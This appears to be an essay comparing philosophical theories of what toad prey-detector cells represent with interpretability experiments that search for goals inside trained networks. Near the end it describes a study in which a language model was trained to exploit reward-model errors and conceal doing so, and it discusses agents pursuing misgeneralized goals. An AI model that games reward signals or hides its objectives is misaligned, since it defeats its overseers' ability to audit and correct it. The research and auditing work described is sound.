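Neander (2015), in *Why I’m not a Content Pragmatist*, compares several possible contents for a burst of T5.2 firing, including food and a wormlike configuration. For a large toad, even a small mouse can count as wormlike. A stunned cricket that an experimenter hangs up and moves broadside on is still food, but it is not wormlike. The two readings therefore disagree about some objects and agree about others:

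| Object that makes the cell fire | If the content is "food" | If the content is "wormlike" |
|---|---|---|
| Walking millipede | Correct | Correct |
| Cardboard worm | Error | Correct |
| Cricket moving broadside on | Correct | Error |
| Cardboard antiworm | Error | Error |

An intact T5.2 cell hardly responds to the last two objects, so these cases arise mainly after brain damage.

A tuning curve cannot show whether a cell represents prey or a moving shape. It plots firing against the shape of an object, and both readings predict the same curve, because a cell that represents prey would use shape as a sign of it. Using real animals as stimuli does not help either. If a cell stays quiet as a cricket passes broadside on, its silence is correct if it represents wormlike shapes and a miss if it represents prey.

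The curve also doesn't show how reliably the shape indicates food. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 small things move past a toad in a meadow and 40 of them are edible. If the cell fires at 36 of the edible things and 4 of the others, its firing raises the chance that an object is edible from 40 per cent to 90 per cent (36 out of 40). In a laboratory where everything that moves is cardboard, the cell's tuning is the same, but the chance is zero whether it fires or not.

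### Neander: the configuration the cells respond to

Neander and Ruth Millikan both defend teleosemantics, the view that a signal's content depends on biological function. On this view, a part's function is what past selection favoured it for doing. A part can have a function it fails to perform, as when a heart stops pumping blood, and this is meant to explain how a signal can be wrong. Neander and Millikan disagree about which function determines the content.

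Neander (2017), in *A Mark of the Mental*, develops a theory of content for perception. Her argument about the toad runs as follows:

1. A perceptual signal represents whatever it has the function of responding to.
2. To respond to something is to fire because of it.
3. Ewert's recordings show that T5.2 cells fire because of how an object is shaped and how it moves, whether or not it is prey.
4. Selection favoured these cells for responding in this way.
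5. So their firing represents a wormlike object at a particular place in the visual field.

The view that the cells represent a moving shape fits Ewert's account of the circuit well, because the circuit explains how a cell could pick out a wormlike object but not how it could pick out food as such. Frances Egan, in *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science*, thinks Neander's detailed use of the toad research should settle the question among teleosemanticists.

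However, the recordings support only the third step. *No Evidential Test for Naturalistic Theories of Content* (2026) points out that Neander also needs a premise from her own theory, that content requires causal sensitivity to the thing represented. Someone who thinks the content is food can accept all of Ewert's data and still reject the first step, so the data illustrate Neander's theory but don't test it.

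Neander also suggests that a theory gains support when it agrees with the contents that scientists ascribe. But scientists' wording is inconsistent. The same 2026 abstract cites three papers on a cell in the moth's ear, which variously describe the cell in terms of ultrasound, bats' echolocation calls and the risk of predation by bats. Ewert's vocabulary is just as hard to use as evidence, because he calls T5.2 cells "prey detectors" but the category "prey" in his experiments is a range of shapes and movements.

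Neander's best reply is that her premise is part of any explanation of how the toad sees, because such an explanation has to mention what the cells respond to. This is a good reason to include the configuration in the content, but a weaker reason to leave food out, since biologists also want to explain why snapping at wormlike things benefits the toad.

### Millikan: what makes the response useful

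Millikan set out her theory in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). Polo Camacho and Symons (2021), in *Millikan’s biological explanation of mental representation*, describe it as an attempt to explain the content of representations by their biological role in an organism's life. Millikan starts with the systems that use a signal, which she calls its consumers. The consumers of the T5.2 cells' signals include the hindbrain circuits that make the toad turn and snap.

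The systems that use a signal exist because using it helped on past occasions. Millikan takes the signal's content to be whatever had to be true of the world for it to help in that way. Snapping helped toads when they swallowed something nourishing, and once the object was in the stomach, its length no longer mattered. The presence of food explains the success, so the content is "food".

On this view, the cells' response to cardboard is an error, as most people would expect. A signal can also be wrong most of the time, because what it represents depends on the occasions when it helped, however rare.

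Peter Schulte, in *How Frogs See the World*, objects that the content Millikan assigns to the equivalent signal in frogs leaves out being small, dark and moving, the properties scientists use to explain a frog's behaviour. It is also unclear which conditions for success the content should include. Snapping at a beetle helps a toad only if the beetle is not poisonous and no heron is nearby. If the content included every such condition, the cells would represent "harmless food with no heron nearby", which is implausible.

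Millikan can answer that a heron's absence is a background condition, like the presence of air, whereas food explains what the snapping is for. This answer works better for herons than for poison, since being non-poisonous is arguably part of being food. She would reply to Schulte that he has described how the frog finds its food, not what the signal represents for the rest of the frog.

Collier (2018), in *Seeing Past Causes*, argues that T5.2 firing represents both wormlike configurations and prey, because the cells have the function of varying with both. The wormlike content explains the visual processing, and the prey content explains why hunting is appropriate. On this view, when the cells fire at cardboard, they represent its shape correctly but misrepresent it as prey.

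Many philosophers would count this as a failure. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* defines the "indeterminacy problem" as allowing several contents in cases where science and common sense support only one. But it is doubtful that science supports only one content for T5.2 cells. If it doesn't, Collier's answer is reasonable, though accepting it means giving up on a single answer to "is the cell wrong?" that works for every purpose.

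### Fodor: selection and coextensive properties

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that evolution could not choose between such readings. In *A Theory of Content and Other Essays* (1990), he discussed frogs, flies and small black dots. Applied to the toad, the argument is:

1. Where toads evolved, nearly everything small that moved lengthwise was food.
2. Toads whose cells fired at such things ate more and left more offspring.
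3. This history is equally true whether we describe the cells as selected for detecting food or for detecting small things that move lengthwise.
4. So the history cannot make one description the cells' real function.

Food and wormlike shape never matched perfectly, since a beetle can be blown sideways and a twig can roll past. But a few exceptions do little to settle whether the cells represent prey or a moving shape, because the toads' success still came from the cases where food and wormlike shape occurred together.

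The usual reply depends on the distinction between selection *of* and selection *for*, which Collier takes from the philosopher Elliott Sober. There was selection *of* hearts that thump, because hearts that pump also thump, but selection only *for* pumping, since silent hearts would have served just as well. Selection can therefore distinguish two properties that always occur together, if only one of them affected fitness.

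The wormlike shape of the toad's prey and its nutritional value both help explain why these cells spread. The shape made the cells fire, and the nutrients made the firing beneficial. The cells would not have helped toads feed if their prey had lacked either property. Sober's distinction excludes properties that had no effect, such as a beetle's smell if neither the cells nor the stomach respond to it, but it gives no basis for choosing between two links in the same causal chain.

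Fodor's conclusion is therefore too strong if it means that selection can never separate coextensive properties, but it seems right about this pair. Neander and Millikan each add a rule for deciding which link in the history determines what the cells represent. Neander counts the link closest to the cells' own work, and Millikan counts the link that brings the benefit. Their disagreement is about these rules, so more detail about toads' ancestors would not resolve it.

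### Dennett: no reader inside the toad

Dennett (1987), in *Eliminate the Middletoad!*, drew a different lesson from Ewert's work. He argued against the idea of a "middletoad", an inner self that reads the incoming signals and decides what to do. In Ewert's scheme, T5.2 firing helps to release a suitable movement through the toad's wiring, and nothing in between has to understand the firing. In Dennett's view, evolution did the "deciding" when it produced that wiring.

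For Dennett, then, translating the firing as "stimulus recognized as prey" is a practical choice. A good translation is limited by what the cell's firing varies with. Within those limits, Ewert prefers "prey" partly because the movements that follow the firing suit prey. Dennett does not say outright in the commentary that the firing has no single exact content. According to Neander's encyclopedia entry, he went further in 1988 and claimed that there is no determinate fact about meanings or functions apart from our interpretations.

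Neander has a good reply to views of this kind. If the correct translation depends on what researchers are trying to explain, it depends on their aims, and an aim is itself about something, such as vision or digestion. If all content depends on interpretation, we still need to explain how the interpreters' own thoughts get their content. A philosopher can avoid this problem by applying the view only to cells and treating people's thoughts separately, but Dennett's view covers people too.

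Egan's position is closer to the restricted kind. She regards "wormlike" as the best description of what T5.2 cells do, but thinks calling this a representation adds nothing to the science. A researcher can map the cells' responses and trace their effects without mentioning content or evolutionary history. The researcher must also map the responses before working out the function, so the function cannot explain them. Neander could answer that the order of discovery proves little, because doctors also learned what hearts do before they knew why animals have them. Egan's point about content is harder to answer, since Ewert's circuit diagram would be the same without the words "represents prey".

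### Three findings from the toad

These positions differ on what happens in some of Ewert's experiments, so the results can at least show what a person must accept to hold each one.

In moving toads, tectal cells' responses vary with an object's real size, which counts against the idea that the cells represent only an image on the retina. The cells could still represent either "food" or "wormlike object", since both refer to things in front of the toad.

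The original puzzle returns at a lower level, though. The toad must work out size from cues, perhaps including visual angle and the focus of its eye. A lens that made a near object seem far away might cause a T5.2 cell to respond to a small strip as it would to a large one. Neander would say the cell had misrepresented the strip's size, but someone could insist that it had correctly represented a combination of angle and focus. Neander needs a reason to say that the cell represents the object's size rather than the cues. The cell's tuning to real size cannot be that reason, because the cues and the size vary together in ordinary conditions.

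A toad that has been fed mealworms by hand comes to hunt the hand too. This behavior alone does not show that the toad's T5.2 cells have changed. If they now fire in response to the hand, then on Millikan's reading the firing can still mean "food", and the hand has become a new and rather poor sign of food.

Neander has to decide whether learning can change the cells' function. If evolution alone fixes it, the trained cells now misrepresent hands as wormlike, but if learning can change it, their content has widened and the hand is no longer an error. In a passage Egan quotes, she allows learning some influence, describing these pathways as adapted by natural selection and then calibrated by maturation and learning. But training also made the toads worse at telling small shapes apart, and it is hard to see why losing an ability should count as acquiring a new function.

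The food reading predicts that toads begin to hunt hands because they receive mealworms. A control group that saw the hand just as often but received no food would test this. If those toads also began to hunt hands, familiarity would explain the change, and the result would not support Millikan's account. If only the fed toads did so, food would help explain how the category changes, although the cells might still not represent food.

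After a pretectal lesion, a toad's T5.2 cells fire strongly at antiworms. If such a toad sees a cricket moving broadside on, Neander can say that the damaged cell misrepresents the cricket as wormlike, which puts the error where the damage is. On Millikan's reading, the firing is correct even though the circuit is broken.

This isn't a serious problem for Millikan, because a faulty detector can still be right by chance, as a stopped clock sometimes is. The food reading can also explain what the lesion has spoiled. In the invented meadow, an intact cell's firing raised the chance of food from 40 to 90 per cent. A cell that fires at all 100 things leaves the chance at 40 per cent, so its firing no longer helps to distinguish the edible ones.

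Egan can describe the damage without appealing to evolution. In her view, a system makes a mistake when it fails to compute the mathematical function that explains its usual success. An adding machine that gives 99 for 57 plus 43 has made a mistake whatever its history. By the same standard, a T5.2 circuit that should subtract height from length has miscomputed if it stops subtracting. But the damaged circuit perfectly computes a different function, one without subtraction. To say that it *should* subtract, we have to choose the intact toad as the standard. Egan would choose it because subtraction explains how toads manage to catch prey, while Neander would say that natural selection already sets the standard.

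### What further recordings could show

The most useful new evidence would come from what happens after a toad snaps at an object. Collier mentions a red earthworm, *Eisenia foetida*, that is distasteful but makes T5.2 cells fire and toads hunt. An experimenter could let toads catch palatable and distasteful objects that have the same shape and movement but are marked with different patterns. Recordings during and after the meal could show whether a signal that food was swallowed or rejected alters the toad's response to the pattern on it.

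If rejection reduced T5.2 firing at the distasteful kind, the toad's brain would be correcting the detector according to whether the object is food. That would support Millikan, because firing at an inedible object would count as an error. If the T5.2 cells kept firing as before and only the hindbrain stopped responding, that would favor Neander's reading, because the cells would still represent the shape and the toad would have learned to use their signal differently.

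Existing results give little sign of such a correction. A toad can finish the hunting sequence without catching anything, although it might still learn from the failure later. Wang and Ewert's toads soon stopped turning towards a familiar pattern, whereas Dennett thought that toads would go on striking at dummies indefinitely. The toads may have learned that the dummy was inedible, or they may equally have grown used to a repeated sight. An experimenter could check by comparing how toads respond to real mealworms behind glass and to mealworms they can eat.

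Even a clear correction signal would leave open what the cells represent. A cell that fires when the toad swallows a beetle might represent food, or it might represent a taste that usually comes with food. Researchers could test this by feeding the toad something that tastes like a beetle but contains no nutrients. They might then find a later signal from the gut that corrects the taste cell, but they would have to ask the same question about the gut signal.

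No recording could settle whether what a cell represents depends on its history. Imagine a toad that came together by chance a moment ago, with the same cells and connections as an ordinary toad. Its T5.2 cells would fire at the same strips, an electrode would record the same spikes, and the toad would hunt the strips in the same way. According to Neander and Millikan, these cells would represent nothing, because nothing in their past had given them a function. According to Egan, the toad's circuit would perform the same calculation as an ordinary toad's.

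## Experiments that look for goals inside artificial networks

An experimenter can read every number inside an artificial neural network, change any of them and run the same input again, which nobody can do with a toad's brain. Researchers also know how the network was trained, because they choose the reward it receives. Even so, they often find it hard to tell what a trained network pursues, or whether anything inside it represents a goal.

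### Terms and methods

An artificial network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit uses weights to combine the numbers it receives from earlier units and passes on the result, which is called its **activation** for a given input. A **trained agent** is a network whose outputs select actions. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights over many attempts so that the actions earn more reward. The weights stay fixed once training ends.

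A **probe** is a small classifier that researchers train separately to predict some fact, such as where an object is, from the network's activations. Like a recording from a neuron, it can only show a correlation. **Ablation** means removing or silencing a component to see what fails, as a lesion does in an animal. In **activation steering**, researchers set activations or add to them to see whether the behaviour changes as predicted, as they do with electrical stimulation in an animal.

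A single unit may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers try to separate them with a second network, called a **sparse autoencoder**. It rewrites a layer's activations as a longer list of numbers, most of which are zero for any one input, and rebuilds the original activations from that list. Each entry is a candidate feature, which researchers try to interpret by looking at the inputs that activate it.

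A goal representation is an internal state that stands for what a system pursues and guides the system's behaviour towards it. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, stress that goals combine with new knowledge. They cite devaluation tests on rats, in which an outcome stops being rewarding or, in their example, the water in a maze moves to a new place. Psychologists take it as evidence of a goal if the rat stops going to the old place after very little further training, whereas a rat that keeps going there may only have a habit.

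### An agent that runs past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) contains the standard example of a network with the wrong goal. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward by reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

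This is **goal misgeneralization**, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but earns little reward because it pursues something other than what its training rewarded. An agent that gets stuck has failed in a different way. Langosco and colleagues separate the two failures by comparing how probable the agent's path would be if it were pursuing some reward with how probable it would be if it were following an arbitrary rule for moving. For a small grid world, they calculated that a path to the goal's former location was millions of times more probable if the agent was pursuing a reward. The path of an agent that got stuck was somewhat more probable if it was following an arbitrary rule.

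Counting coins is a poor way to detect the failure, because an agent that runs to the end of a level will hit some coins by accident. In a later rerun, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, only slightly more often than a baseline agent, which got it in 55.50 per cent.

The coin was always at the end of the level during training, so both "reach the coin" and "go right" earned full reward. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) got a similar result in *Goal Misgeneralization* by spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level. The agent could then cope with a coin anywhere. The network could evidently learn to pursue coins when going right did not always earn full reward.

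The agent might have been heading for the wall beside the coin rather than simply going right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there. The critic, a part of the system that estimates future reward during training, had learned to respond to a different cue. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them.

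The team also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 runs, leaving out those where the red line blocked the way. Colour mattered more than shape, which nobody could have predicted from the reward.

These tests separated the cue from the target well. But like experiments that show a toad pieces of cardboard, they establish what the agent responds to without identifying anything inside the network that represents it.

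### Channels that follow the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the internal workings of a related agent that Langosco's team had trained. Its network has 3.5 million weights, thousands of times fewer than the language model discussed below. In training, the agent had to find a piece of cheese that was always within the top-right 5 by 5 squares of the maze.

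When the cheese was not in the corner, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes forked, it reached the cheese 71.4 per cent of the time. A statistical model based on three distances predicted the outcome with 82.4 per cent accuracy. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped to predict the agent's choice even after the researchers allowed for the number of steps. Only the number of steps should matter to an efficient maze-solver, since it cannot walk through walls. The agent's pursuit of the cheese therefore seems to depend partly on how near the cheese looks.

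About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers. The team inspected these channels and found eleven in which the high values tracked the cheese's position in the maze. To test whether the network used these eleven, they replaced their activations with ones from another maze and looked at the agent's most probable move at the fork. Across 200 mazes, the move changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The cheese position represented in these channels therefore affects what the agent does.

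A second measurement is less convincing. Averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, the replacement changed the agent's action probabilities by 1.26 per cent with randomly placed cheese and by 0.88 per cent with the cheese in the same place, so most of the average effect remained when the cheese had not moved. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that this result is weaker than they would expect if the channels carried only the cheese's position. This may be partly because averaging over all squares gives little weight to the few where the agent has a real choice.

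The team then steered the agent by setting one of 32,768 activations to a high value. The agent often headed for the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. It was much harder to send to some places, especially those far from the usual route to the top-right corner.

To measure control, the team took the probability of each correct step along the direct path to a square and calculated their geometric mean:

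score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average score was 0.647 when the team edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Over a path of ten steps, that difference doubles the agent's chance of making no wrong move, from 1.3 to 2.6 per cent. The team had removed the cheese from these mazes before editing, so it could not draw the agent away from the target square. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. The team shows this comparison as coloured maps without giving an average, and concludes that the network has other mechanisms for tracking cheese that they did not find.

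In another intervention, close to an ablation, the team computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector during a run made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese. In many mazes, the agent behaved just as it did when the cheese was absent.

This last result raises doubt about whether the channels represent a goal. If they only encoded the cheese's location, and later layers produced the pursuit, editing them would still redirect the agent, and subtracting the cheese vector would still have an effect like hiding the cheese. A devaluation test could help, in which researchers briefly train the agent in mazes where cheese carries a penalty, until it avoids cheese. If the channels still marked the cheese afterward, they would be better described as a detector than as a goal. The existing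 tests separated the cheese from the corner but not from its own appearance, because the mazes contained no decoy that looked like cheese and earned no reward.

### Reading plans and maps with probes

An agent can also represent how it will reach something. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four target squares. A bad push can make the puzzle impossible to solve, so planning ahead helps. The team wanted to know whether the agent had learned to plan without a built-in component for predicting the results of its moves.

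The agent's activations form grids that match the 8 by 8 board, with 32 numbers per square in each of three layers. For every square, the team trained probes to predict two things about the future: the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. In both cases the answer could also be "never". A probe of this kind gives each answer k a score

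score = w_k · g

where g is the list of 32 activations and w_k is a list of 32 weights. With five possible answers, the probe has 160 weights, too few to solve a puzzle by itself. It predicted the agent's moves far better than a similar probe that received only the picture of the board.

When the team drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows mostly formed routes from boxes to targets. The predictions also got better when the team made the agent wait five moves before acting, which gave it fifteen more rounds of internal computation. One would expect this if the agent were improving a plan while it waited.

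In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied probes to a much larger network, the language model GPT-OSS-20B. The model received a text grid of walls and open cells, with symbols for its own position and the goal, and had to reach the goal one step at a time.

The team first tested the model's behaviour in grids where a key lay near the route but there was no door for it to open. The model reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of these runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17 per cent, and 75 per cent of its wasted moves were towards the key. In other grids, which had two equally short routes and a key on one of them, the model collected the key 67.3 per cent of the time. The team suspects that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. These grids separated a cue, the key,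 from the target, and the cue had some influence even though the instructions stated the goal.

The team then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations just before it began its written reasoning. On grids of 11 by 11 cells, a simple linear probe identified 39.1 per cent of cells correctly, and a probe with an extra layer identified 75.7 per cent. A more powerful probe can find information that a simple one misses, but it can also do more of the computation itself, which makes its success harder to attribute to the network. The better probe usually found the goal but tended to mark neighbouring cells as the goal too. On average, its top prediction was less than two steps from the goal, even on the largest grids.

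The team used the reconstructed maps to test whether the model's mistakes made sense. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one, and the team concludes that many failures come from a blurred map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This conclusion may be too strong, because several moves can be equally good in an open grid, so some mistakes will be right by chance even on a badly wrong map. A comparison with randomly distorted maps would show how many. Averaged over grid sizes, the model's moves also fitted the real grid (86.9 per cent) better than the reconstructed one (82.5 per cent). The team attributes this to the probe having to choose a single cell for the goal, but the model could also have been using information the probe did not read.

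Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves. It got the first move right in 41.5 per cent of cases using activations from before the written reasoning, and 66.5 per cent using activations from after it. Its best result for getting all of the first five moves right was 7.3 per cent, using activations from before the reasoning. Random guessing would get all five right about once in a thousand attempts, but this is a weak baseline because routes through a grid often continue in the same direction for several steps.

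All of these probe results are correlations, and the inputs did not separate the goal from the symbol that marked it, so a probe that finds the goal cell may only be detecting a character in the text. Researchers could try to separate the two by applying the probe to the grids with useless keys and checking whether the reconstructed goal shifts towards the key on the runs in which the model goes to collect it.

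### When the network does not use what a probe reads

The simplest way to check a probe's finding is to change the activations it reads. Bush and colleagues did this by adding a probe's own weights to the activations for a square:

new g = g + w_k

This always raises the probe's score for answer k at that square, so the evidence has to come from a change in the agent's behavior rather than in the probe's reading there.

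The team designed Sokoban levels with a short route and a long one. In half of the levels, the agent could take either route to the boxes, and in the other half, a box could take either route to a target. The agent normally takes the short route. The team added the weights for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with random weights of similar size. The table gives the percentage of successes across 200 levels of each kind.

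| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe weights | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The edits based on the probes worked much better, which is good evidence that the agent uses the information the probes read. But random weights also worked surprisingly often, and some worked far more often than others. For the agent's route in layer 3, the five sets of random weights had an average success rate of 27.8%, with a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points. Success rates cannot be negative, so at least one set must have succeeded in more than two-thirds of the levels. Perhaps adding almost anything to the squares on the short route disrupts the plan there, and the agent takes the long route because it is the only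 one left. An experimenter who had tried only the most successful random set might have mistaken its success for control over the plan.

Disruption is unlikely to explain the main result, because edits using the probe weights succeeded so consistently. The decoded plan also changed on squares that the team had not edited, as expected if the agent was building a new route. The experiment therefore shows that the edits steered the agent's route. However, both routes led to the same boxes and targets, so the experiment does not show what, if anything, represents the target as something to reach.

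Arghal and colleagues had less success in changing the language model's moves. They used activation patching, copying activations from a run in which the goal or the agent was in a different cell of the grid. They had used probes to decode the map from a few marker tokens that separate parts of the conversation, but patching a single layer at such tokens did not change the model's moves. The moves changed only when they patched every layer at once, at either the grid's tokens or the last token before the move. Patching every layer at the grid's tokens is almost the same as giving the model a different grid, so that result provides little evidence about how the model uses its map.

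The probe was therefore reading information in a place where changing it made no difference. The model may not use that copy of the map. Or it may have several copies and also be able to use the text of the grid, so that correct information from elsewhere makes up for the edit. The experiments were preliminary and cannot distinguish between these explanations. In either case, a probe's high accuracy was a poor guide to where an intervention would work.

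Steering can mislead in the opposite way, by working through activity that the network never produces on its own. The maze experiments give some reason to suspect this. Mini and colleagues chose the value for their single-channel edit, +5.5, by trying different values on one maze. They were surprised that the network behaved coherently when they added vectors to its activations, since its training had never included anything similar. Subtracting the cheese vector reduced the agent's pursuit of cheese, but adding it did not increase that pursuit. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner attracted the agent to the corner, but subtracting it did not drive the agent away. If these vectors simply set how strongly the agent pursues something, both adding and subtracting them should have had an effect.

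None of this proves that the edited activity was unnatural. Researchers could test that by comparing it with the activity that real cheese produces at the same square. Replacing activations with ones from another maze is safer, because a real maze produced those values. Even so, no maze may produce them in combination with the rest of the network's activity.

### Sparse autoencoders and a hidden objective

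Unlike a probe, which can find only what researchers thought to look for, a sparse autoencoder produces a list of features that researchers interpret afterwards. Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, applied one to a small agent trained to play the Game of Hidden Rules. The agent saw nine objects and put them one at a time into four buckets, and a hidden rule determined which bucket accepted each shape. There were two possible rules. No shape belonged in the same bucket under both rules, so the agent had to guess its first move, and the game's response revealed which rule applied. In the runs the team describes, the agent often tried one rule first and switched to the other if the game rejected its move.

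The team trained the autoencoder to keep three quantities small at once:

error in rebuilding the activations + β × total feature activity + 0.1 × error in predicting the agent's action scores

The second term keeps most features at zero. The third is unusual because it favours features that predict what the agent is about to do.

To score the result, the team selected features that were active mainly when the agent chose a particular shape or bucket. At one setting, a feature qualified only if at least 80 per cent of the decisions that activated it fit the concept. For buckets, at least one selected feature was active on every relevant decision. But when any of them was active, the agent had chosen that bucket only 51.3 per cent of the time. This can happen because features that are right about the same decisions may be wrong about different ones. Suppose four features are all active on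 the same 40 correct decisions, and each is also active on 10 wrong decisions that the others are not. Each feature is right 80 per cent of the time, but the group is right in only 40 cases out of 80.

The training favoured features that predict actions, which makes the perfect score for catching bucket choices less surprising. One feature was active when the agent began a game by putting a circle in bucket 1, which is correct under one rule and wrong under the other. Tan's team connects this feature with testing a hypothesis about the rule. But it could equally represent the move itself, since in this game a guess about the rule and the move that tests it always occur together. Adding a third rule that agreed with one of the others about circles but differed elsewhere would help to separate the guess from the move. The evidence is correlational, with no ablation or steering to show that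 the agent uses these features.

In all these studies, researchers had to infer the network's goal. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues instead gave a language model an objective so that others could try to find it. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that scores answers in place of human judges. The team first trained their model on invented documents describing 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when it does not belong. They then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of these errors and for not revealing that it did so.

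A model trained this way might only have picked up 47 odd habits. But it also began to exploit the other five errors, which it had read about but had never been rewarded for exploiting. During the test, it exploited new errors that it read about in news articles, and it did so more often than it adopted preferences that the articles attributed to others, so a general tendency to copy whatever an article describes cannot explain the result. These tests separated the objective from the rewarded habits much better than most experiments on networks do. They still measure only behaviour, and Marks's team defines an objective by consistent behaviour across many settings, without requiring that anything inside the model represent it.

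Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. The three with access to its weights and training data found the objective, and the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not. The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder to find features that were highly active on the revealing documents. This correlation between features and text led the team to the answer through the training data. Marks and colleagues note that a simpler search for documents with related meanings could have done the same job. They also warn that their audit may have been unrealistically easy, because a few documents stated the relevant facts outright. By contrast, the CoinRun agent's tendency to go right came from the layout of its levels, and no document in its training described it.

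Researchers can now repeat such audits more easily. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a copy of the model and its training data for testing other methods. *AuditBench* (2026) evaluates auditing techniques on models with hidden behaviours.

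## What the animal circuits suggest about finding goals in networks

A toad hunts cardboard because cardboard can move the way prey does. The CoinRun agent runs past the coin because, in training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. In toads, zebrafish and flies, researchers have worked back from this kind of behaviour to particular cells, which suggests an argument about networks:

1. Researchers have traced cue-keyed drives in animals to identifiable cells.
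2. Trained networks may also pursue a cue in place of the thing their training rewarded.
3. Recording, lesions and stimulation have counterparts that work on networks.
4. So these counterparts may find what a network pursues.

The claim about animals is strongest for zebrafish, where exciting a single pretectal cell can start a hunt. It is weaker for toads, because nobody has silenced the T5.2 cells alone. Researchers also chose favourable cases, animals with stereotyped behaviour that a simple dummy can release, so their success in tracing some drives doesn't show that they could trace most.

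The CoinRun and maze agents are enough to support the modest claim that networks *may* pursue cues. As Shah and colleagues stress in *Goal Misgeneralization*, this can happen even when the designers have specified the reward correctly, so checking the reward is no substitute for checking the network. The evidence from language models is more mixed. Useless keys attracted the model that Arghal and colleagues tested, but did little to stop it reaching its goal. When two routes were equally short, its success rate was 71.4 per cent with a key on one of them and 75.5 per cent without, a difference that could easily be chance in about 100 pairs of runs.

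Several philosophers have compared frogs or toads with AI systems, but mainly to ask how an internal state gets its content. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) compares the natural selection of toads' perceptual states to the training of a language model's weights. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) starts from the point that frogs' tendency to snap at little black flying things lasted because those things were usually flies. It then looks for something similar in the training history of language models. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) raises the familiar worry that a frog's state could equally mean "fly" or "small, dark, flying thing".

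The argument above is about how to find a state, while these comparisons concern what the state means once someone has found it. That argument and the four lessons drawn from it are extrapolations from the animal and network studies. Neither Ewert nor the teams studying networks reached these conclusions.

### A test on a microprocessor

The weakest step is the assumption that methods used on animal circuits also work on networks. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried methods from neuroscience on a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor found in early home computers that engineers already understand completely. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the processor's behaviours.

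For the lesions, the researchers forced each of the 3,510 transistors permanently on, one at a time, and checked whether the processor could still draw the first frame of each of three games. Damage to any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors each stopped two games when damaged, and 186 stopped only one. Those 186 perform simple operations, such as part of an addition, that many programs could use, so it would be misleading to call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors".

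Tuning curves were just as misleading. A few transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel displayed. Jonas and Kording show five of these transistors, which they knew had no direct role in setting that brightness. They suspect the tuning reflected different stages of the game.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" also compressed the activity of all the transistors into six components. Some closely followed the processor's clock or its switching between reading and writing memory. These matches were real but explained little about how the processor computes. Each feature from a sparse autoencoder could likewise match something real without revealing the network's goals.

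Jonas and Kording had a complete wiring diagram, no random noise and control over every part. Researchers who study artificial networks have much the same advantages, but this experiment shows that these are not enough to understand how a system works.

The study is weaker evidence against the toad work than it first appears. Whole games differ in many ways, and Jonas and Kording say they would have learned more from lesions if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation. Ewert's comparison was much closer to that, because a worm and an antiworm can be the same strip moving in different directions.

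The processor experiment also recorded only whether a game started, so it could not distinguish a part that selects what the machine does from a part that keeps it running. A lesion that redirects a behaviour is more informative than one that stops it. Toads with pretectal lesions, for example, kept hunting but hunted different things.

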